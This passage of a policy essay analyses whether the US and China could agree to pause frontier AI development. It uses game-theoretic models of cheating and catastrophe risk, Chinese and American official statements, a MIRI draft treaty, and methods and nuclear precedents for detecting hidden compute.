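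Policies that slow diffusion make a longer pause possible. Halving the diffusion rate in Gan's model lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 15 and allows a pause that lowers the chance of catastrophe to 18%. So someone who fears losing the lead has a reason to support stronger security at American laboratories and measures against distillation, whatever they think of a pause.

The risks in this scenario are far higher than most AI researchers expect, and the follower never changes its behaviour in response to the leader. The rules might well rank differently under other assumptions.

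### What the lead is worth

With no rule, the leader wins Gan's race, but its own programme causes 67 of the 80 points of risk, so a country can keep its lead and still lose nearly everything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If so, who leads matters mainly because a careful leader can use its lead to build more safely, and a leader that uses none of its lead this way benefits less from having it.

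An invented example shows how the danger affects the choice. Suppose America has a 90% chance of leading if it races and a 70% chance if it slows down. Suppose also that racing carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, and that slowing down halves this risk to 10%. If an American lead is worth 1, a Chinese lead v and a catastrophe 0, then racing is worth 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1v) and slowing down is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3v). Slowing down is better when v is above about 0.47.

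| Risk of catastrophe if America races | Risk if it slows down | Slowing down is better if a Chinese lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | More than 87% of an American lead |
| 20% | 10% | More than 47% of an American lead |
| 40% | 20% | Anything, even if it is as bad as a catastrophe |

Two people with the same low opinion of the Chinese government can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trump's argument about China depends heavily on his view that the dangers are a hoax. If he accepted even a moderate risk, he would have to say how much worse a Chinese lead would be, and how much a particular rule would reduce America's chance of leading.

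### When two rivals could agree to stop

In the second half of the paper, Gan asks whether the two countries might agree to pause development of more capable AI while continuing safety research. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly while the other pauses | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

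These payoffs come from assumed values. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, and expects half of that control, worth 2, when neither has pulled ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and racing subtracts 0.8. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.

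Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will agree to monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than that. If one country cheats and the other finds out in time, the other restarts development and both end up with 1.0. Inspectors can deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it, because cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

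The longer the pause lasts, the sooner cheating must be detected. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though neither country is using it to build more capable AI. A secret programme that begins later therefore has more chips and closes the same gap faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch the leader if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. To keep a 32% chance of discovering the programme within a shorter time, the countries must pay for more monitoring. When the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than each country's gain of 1.5 from the pause, and the agreement is no longer worth having.

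| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot begin |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. At month 31.8, too little time remains for the follower to catch up, so with cheaper monitoring the agreement can last until cheating could no longer succeed. Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer, so both countries gain more from keeping to it.

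These dates are not forecasts, since Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. When Gan uses the scenario's own much higher risks, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. Even in the main example, at the point where cheating just stops being worthwhile, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of getting away with it, and both countries may race even though an agreement would benefit them.

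The model also counts it as a defeat for the leader if the follower overtakes it during the pause. Yet in Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start still loses the race, even if the leader doesn't respond for three years, because the leader then restarts with more compute and finishes first, in month 39.6. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for hacking or war.

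An agreement seems easier to keep while the follower has far fewer chips, and a pause that lets both sides keep adding chips seems to become more fragile every month. Limits on new chips might therefore make a long pause more stable than limits on training alone would. Export controls also give the leader more time to respond, but they have made the Chinese government more suspicious of American proposals to slow down.

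### China's own rules and statements

China regulates AI more than the United States does. Its first major AI rules, adopted in 2021, cover algorithms that recommend content. Rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public, most companies must assess its security and register its algorithm with the authorities. The chatbot's answers must also respect "core socialist values". But the 2023 rules exempt research and development of AI that is not offered to the Chinese public, so they do not limit how capable a model a laboratory may train. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that China still has no comprehensive AI law.

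Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders while going through checks before release that no American law imposes. This weakens the claim that testing or disclosure duties would lose America the race. The comparison is imperfect, since many of those checks concern political content and the Chinese government also helps its companies.

Chinese officials have taken some interest in the dangers that worry Amodei. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that an updated safety framework from the country's cyberspace regulator warns of larger AI cyberattacks and calls for monitoring whether AI could escape human control. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from Britain's 2023 summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied a new Chinese association for AI safety and found that its experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks,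 but judged that safety still came second to economic growth in Chinese policy.

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that developing and governing AI should be a global effort and complained that some countries were stretching the idea of national security too far (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). That month China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the EU (Euronews, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*).

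The Chinese government rejected the September calls for a slowdown within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The ministry also makes a version of the inevitability argument. According to Mixnews, a Latvian site summarising an NBC report, Beijing considers AI's rapid improvement a worldwide trend that nobody can stop, and wants countries to cooperate on the risks instead.

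Chinese officials were answering a proposal that would have kept their country behind. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted to keep the chip restrictions. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the state-run Global Times, which called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The officials' rejection of those terms is weak evidence about whether China would accept a pause that bound both countries equally.

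The replies from Chinese scientists in December are stronger evidence, because they were about development itself. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions based on one worry or another. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace.

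The disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao would still restrict systems able to exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong compared AI safety to civil aviation, which has strict safety requirements, and Amodei has also used aviation as a model. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the panel, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set. An agreement that restricts only AI that builds its own successors might therefore get more support in China than a general slowdown, though these men advise the government but do not set its policy.

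### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The written results are thin.

| Subject | Where it is recorded | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI incidents (September) | Announcements by both governments | Who will staff it, which incidents count, and what follows an alert |
| A dialogue on "super intelligence" (September) | White House statement | Whether it has met since |
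| More cooperation on AI (November) | Chinese summary of the talks | What the cooperation will consist of |
| Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (November) | No written statement | Which decisions and operations it covers |

ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the incident channel would work. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent, who announced the dialogue's aims, also wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models. Kanchwala found no sign of a separate follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

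The evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement to the television channel CNBC on 20 November. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's official news agency gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

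Neither meeting produced a commitment to slow down. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump rejected international regulation of AI on the same trip. But in September the two governments did agree to set up a way to warn each other of accidents, which they would need if they wanted to limit AI together.

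### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Homeland Security News Wire calls the idea of a race that America must win at all costs wrong both as a description and as a guide to policy. Superintelligence could be the finish line in such a race, because the first country to build it might gain a decisive and permanent advantage. The White House's 2025 AI plan instead describes a contest in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Countries compete for such things for decades, and a few months' delay seldom settles the result.

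Chinese policy also seems to fit that long competition better. The government's August 2025 plan is to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, with targets for how widely people and companies use it but no date for superintelligence. The government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips they are allowed to have. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to build up its own suppliers. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive within two years and decide the future would probably buy every chip it could get and stop its best laboratories from publishing their models for Americans to download.

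Other evidence suggests the opposite. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is AI with general human-level abilities, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Chinese companies have rented and smuggled chips on a large scale. A secret state programme would not appear in published plans. The Chinese government could also change its mind quickly if American models began to give the United States a clear military advantage.

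China seems to be competing hard in AI without staking everything on reaching superintelligence first. That weakens the claim that any American delay would be fatal, but it does not mean China would stop if America did. Chinese companies earn money from better models, the government wants economic growth, and according to Mint, Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown. Chinese officials would probably still distrust American motives even if Washington changed its tone. China might well use an American pause to catch up, even if it had never planned to take the lead.

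The same evidence also suggests how much each government's position depends on the other's. American politicians give China as their reason for refusing to slow down, while Chinese state media treat American calls for a slowdown as a trick to keep China behind. Neither government has yet had to answer an offer from the other to stop on equal terms, so their current refusals are weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

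### Unilateral, conditional and mutual restraint

People who say that China would win usually imagine **unilateral restraint**, in which one country holds back regardless of what the other does. President Nixon did this when he ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union expanded its own. If China behaved similarly, an American promise never to build more capable AI would eventually give China the lead. A fixed pause would do the same if it lasted longer than China needed to catch up. China would need 12 months in Gan's scenario, but only six if it could keep pace without learning anything from America. The objection is a sound one against permanent or very long unilateral halts, at least for anyone who thinks it matters which country leads.

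The argument is much weaker against lighter rules that one country adopts alone. Suppose every finished American model has to spend 30 days in testing before release. American developers would lose 30 days of their lead in released models, but only once, because they can train the next model during the testing. A rule that delays research would set them back further. If each generation of models takes six months to build, and developers must then wait two months before using it to help build the next, the delays add up to six months over three generations. China would lose some of that time as well, because it would have less American work to learn from.

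**Conditional restraint** lasts only as long as a condition holds. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A government could similarly promise to slow AI development while its lead stays above a certain size, or while its rival slows down too. In the simple version of Gan's model, a leader that wanted to keep a three-month lead could halt for nine months if the follower depended heavily on diffusion, but for only three if the follower relied on its own research. The leader would have to judge which was true from what the follower did after the halt, and keep its own staff, chips and data ready for a restart.

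The danger is that the other side prepares in secret. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began a large series of tests that must have taken months to prepare. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later, but it was not ready to test on the same scale. The China argument therefore succeeds against conditional restraint only if China could gain a decisive lead before the United States noticed and restarted.

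Under **mutual restraint**, both countries accept the same limits, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did when they signed the test-ban treaty of August 1963. In Gan's scenario, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year. But a joint pause can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader. The chance falls to 7% with a joint pause of 24 months and 2.3% with one of 36. These figures again assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79% chance, because the follower completes its own dangerous development afterwards. The pause would then have to end with terms for how both countries continue.

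The objection that China will go ahead anyway does not apply to a mutual pause that China has joined and is keeping. An opponent can still say that China would never sign. China's statements in 2026 give that claim some support, though nobody has tested it by offering China a pause on equal terms. An opponent can also say that China would sign and then cheat. The strength of that objection depends on whether other countries could find a secret training programme in time to respond.

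## Checking whether secret development could be found

A country that breaks a pause has to hide the work from other governments until it is too late for them to respond. Whether it succeeds depends on how many chips the work takes and how soon somebody would find them.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI researchers have drafted a whole treaty with this problem in mind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, with these limits:

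| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

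The 10^24 limit is about a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used for R1 and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. People could keep using existing models.

The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to evade. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24, so someone with only a few undeclared chips would find it very hard to complete a banned training run.

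Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would watch the data centres with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Where these checks could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

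The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways of training outside monitored facilities. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.

Countries would reach the full treaty in stages. The United States and China would first make joint declarations and start tracking chips, then exchange confidential yearly reports and warn each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test the inspections. Once the treaty was in force, authorities would aim to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues allow two years for finding the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day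 deadline for registering all of them.

Scher and colleagues concede that showing convincingly that a government has no secret project is a significant challenge, because a state could undermine its own search for chips. They also accept that the limits would have to tighten if algorithms kept improving. At the threefold yearly improvement they assume, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one shortly after two and a half years. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI thinks most likely, it would fall below one chip in about 15 months. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Scher and colleagues want to ban research mainly for this reason.

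### What can be observed

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought most of the world's AI chips | Smuggling and resale | Sellers' records, but no international register |
| Power use | Sites that draw 10 megawatts or more day and night | Many factories and cryptocurrency miners do too | Utilities' records, which foreign governments seldom see |
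| Buildings | Data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Smaller ones look like ordinary buildings | Satellites that governments and private researchers already use |
| Staff | Experts who disappear into undisclosed work | A small team may attract no attention | Intelligence agencies, but no agreed monitoring |
| Informants | Projects of any size | Nobody can count on one coming forward | Whistleblower laws in California and the EU, but no international asylum scheme |
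| Inspectors inside companies | What declared chips are doing | They don't see undeclared sites | Company promises such as Amodei's embedded evaluators, but no treaty inspectors |

Sales records cover the most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data in *How to Catch a GPU*. The data trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents would be about six times the number needed for a three-month training run the size of Grok 4's, though one owner is unlikely to have them all. Investigators may also know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of them, but it was looking only for very large sites.

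Satellites work well for finding large data centres because chips produce so much heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment far too big for an ordinary building of its size. The cooling for a data centre a tenth as powerful looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They admit that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

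Power use will become less revealing as chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, but chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, the same performance would need about 32 megawatts.

Power readings from a declared data centre can help to show what its chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested how often five-minute readings reveal training that an operator is trying to disguise. Most disguises failed, and the better ones made training slower or less efficient. The test was set so that 1% of readings from an innocent site would raise a false alarm, or about three of the 288 readings in a day. The best-disguised runs set off the alarm several times as often, so longer runs produce more evidence. But inspectors can use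 this method only if they know that the site exists and can get its readings.

Informants could expose projects that are too small for satellites to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of human sources as highly feasible within a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that informants will matter more as AI fills other channels with disinformation and makes electronic communications less secure. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 shows how valuable one informant can be, but by then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade.

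A government has many more ways to find a secret project at home than abroad. It can search buildings, question suppliers and electricians, and require owners to report their chips. A large training run would therefore be much harder for a private company to hide from its own government than for a government to hide from its rivals.

### Estimates of what could stay hidden

The next table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second. That is two and a half times the rate used in the earlier cost estimates for frontier training runs, mainly because it assumes less precise arithmetic.

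| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to match Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 | Chance of discovery, according to Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Good, and hiding it would be difficult |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 19 months | Fairly good, unless someone is hiding it well |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Much lower |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | Very low from outside |

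A thousand hidden chips could therefore break the treaty's limit in less than two weeks but would be almost useless for matching a frontier model of 2025. If algorithms kept improving at the tenfold rate, however, matching Grok 4 after two years would take 5 × 10^24 operations, which the same chips could perform in two months.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a proposed deal in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and later pause development. The group estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its rules competently. *Introducing Plan A* reports that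 the group thinks investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, those in the largest data centres by the sites' size and power use and the rest through customer records.

The range would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. By 2029 there would be many more chips, and the group's median estimate for a secret project, before allowing for the possibility of its discovery, was 1.5 million. These figures come from a model that relies heavily on judgement. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

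Suppose satellites, sales records and informants each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret AI project. If the three were independent, there would be a 66% chance that at least one exposed it. But a competent government would try to evade all three at once, so the real chance would probably be lower.

### The record on secret nuclear programmes

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, states that accept inspections declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the sites. Inspectors search separately for undeclared sites, with mixed results.

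| Programme | How others learned of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1940s | American aircraft collected fallout after the first test in 1949 | American intelligence had thought 1953 the likeliest date |
| South Africa, 1970s and 1980s | Satellite photographs showed a test site in 1977 | It cancelled the test but built six bombs, which it admitted only in 1993 |
| Iraq, 1980s | Inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War | They dismantled it before Iraq had a bomb |
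| North Korea, from the 1980s | Inspectors' samples in 1992 did not match its declaration | It refused further access and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya, 1990s to 2003 | Western agencies infiltrated its suppliers and had a shipment seized | It gave up the programme |
| Iran, from the 1980s | An exile group exposed one secret enrichment site in 2002, and Western governments another in 2009 | Sanctions, a deal in 2015 and air strikes in 2025 |
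| Syria, until 2007 | Israeli intelligence identified a reactor | Israel bombed it before it operated |

Iraq is the clearest case of inspection failing. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre during the 1980s, but they checked declared material and missed secret work elsewhere on the site. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Iraq later became the best-known false alarm too, when the United States and Britain invaded in 2003, partly over weapons programmes that it no longer had.

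Foreign intelligence contributed to most of the successes. Scher and colleagues note that governments gave the agency satellite images and documents about Iran, and that intelligence supported its demand for a special inspection in North Korea. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on the same help.

This record gives some reason to expect that large secret projects will be found, but much less reason to expect that they will be found quickly. The two Iranian sites became public roughly two to three years after work on them began, and the Syrian reactor after about six. That was soon enough because enriching uranium or building a reactor takes years, but a government that already had enough chips in a working data centre might need only months to train a model.

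### Detection time and response time

A discovery helps only if there is still time to act on it:

time to detect + time to respond < time the rule-breaker needs to succeed

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months, and other countries need three months to stop it after finding it, so they must find it within the first nine. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. The table shows how this chance changes with other figures.

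| Time the project needs | 3-month response, 5% monthly chance of detection | 3-month response, 10% chance | 6-month response, 5% chance | 6-month response, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 66% | 89% | 60% | 85% |
| 12 months | 37% | 61% | 26% | 47% |
| 6 months | 14% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

If a secret project needs only six months and the response to detecting it also takes six, doubling the monthly chance of detection doesn't help, because the response will come too late. Projects can become this short during a pause, because in Gan's scenario a cheater needs less time as compute grows.

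Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for this reason. An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the treaty's executive council ordered an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If these deadlines were met, inspectors could be inside within two weeks of the first complaint.

Getting the country to stop could take far longer. About 14 years passed between the suspicious samples and North Korea's first nuclear test, and neither negotiations nor sanctions prevented the test. Governments that want to respond quickly to secret AI development would have to agree on penalties beforehand and be ready to apply them.

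### Objections to inspection

Inspectors could learn trade and military secrets, and no government wants a rival's officials inside its defence data centres. Lawfare describes how cryptography might reduce this problem by letting a country prove that it ran an agreed check on private data without revealing the data. Systems for AI treaties are still at an early stage, however. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI researcher Cankaya describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres, but calls the design a working draft and asks specialists to point out mistakes. Scher and colleagues expect chips with strong built-in monitoring to take another two to five years to develop.

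Until then, they would let governments give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic checks. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but it weakens inspection where a government is most likely to hide something.

They also acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor computing, but reply that a company or government with superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. This reply will persuade only people who think someone might build superintelligence soon.

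Small-scale research is harder to detect. A few people with ordinary computers might find a much more efficient way to train models, and neither satellites nor power meters would reveal it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. But they argue that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They expect most of these researchers to obey a ban, and the field to advance slowly without journals, funding or large experiments. Inspectors might also notice new methods when they review medium-sized training runs.

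These measures would probably slow such research a good deal, but they could not rule out a secret breakthrough. So the claim that someone will carry on in secret is much stronger for research ideas than for frontier training runs. A small team would still need many chips to turn its idea into a frontier model, unless the idea reduced the number needed to a few.

A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. The draft is weak here because every member of the executive council must agree to an inspection of a suspected site. At first, the members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

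They would answer that both countries could still use satellites and spies, and that refusing an inspection would arouse suspicion, as North Korea's refusal did. The draft lets members respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres. Such threats might deter a small country that depends on imported chips, but they are much less credible against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. If one of those two refused an inspection, a more realistic penalty would be for the other to end its own pause.
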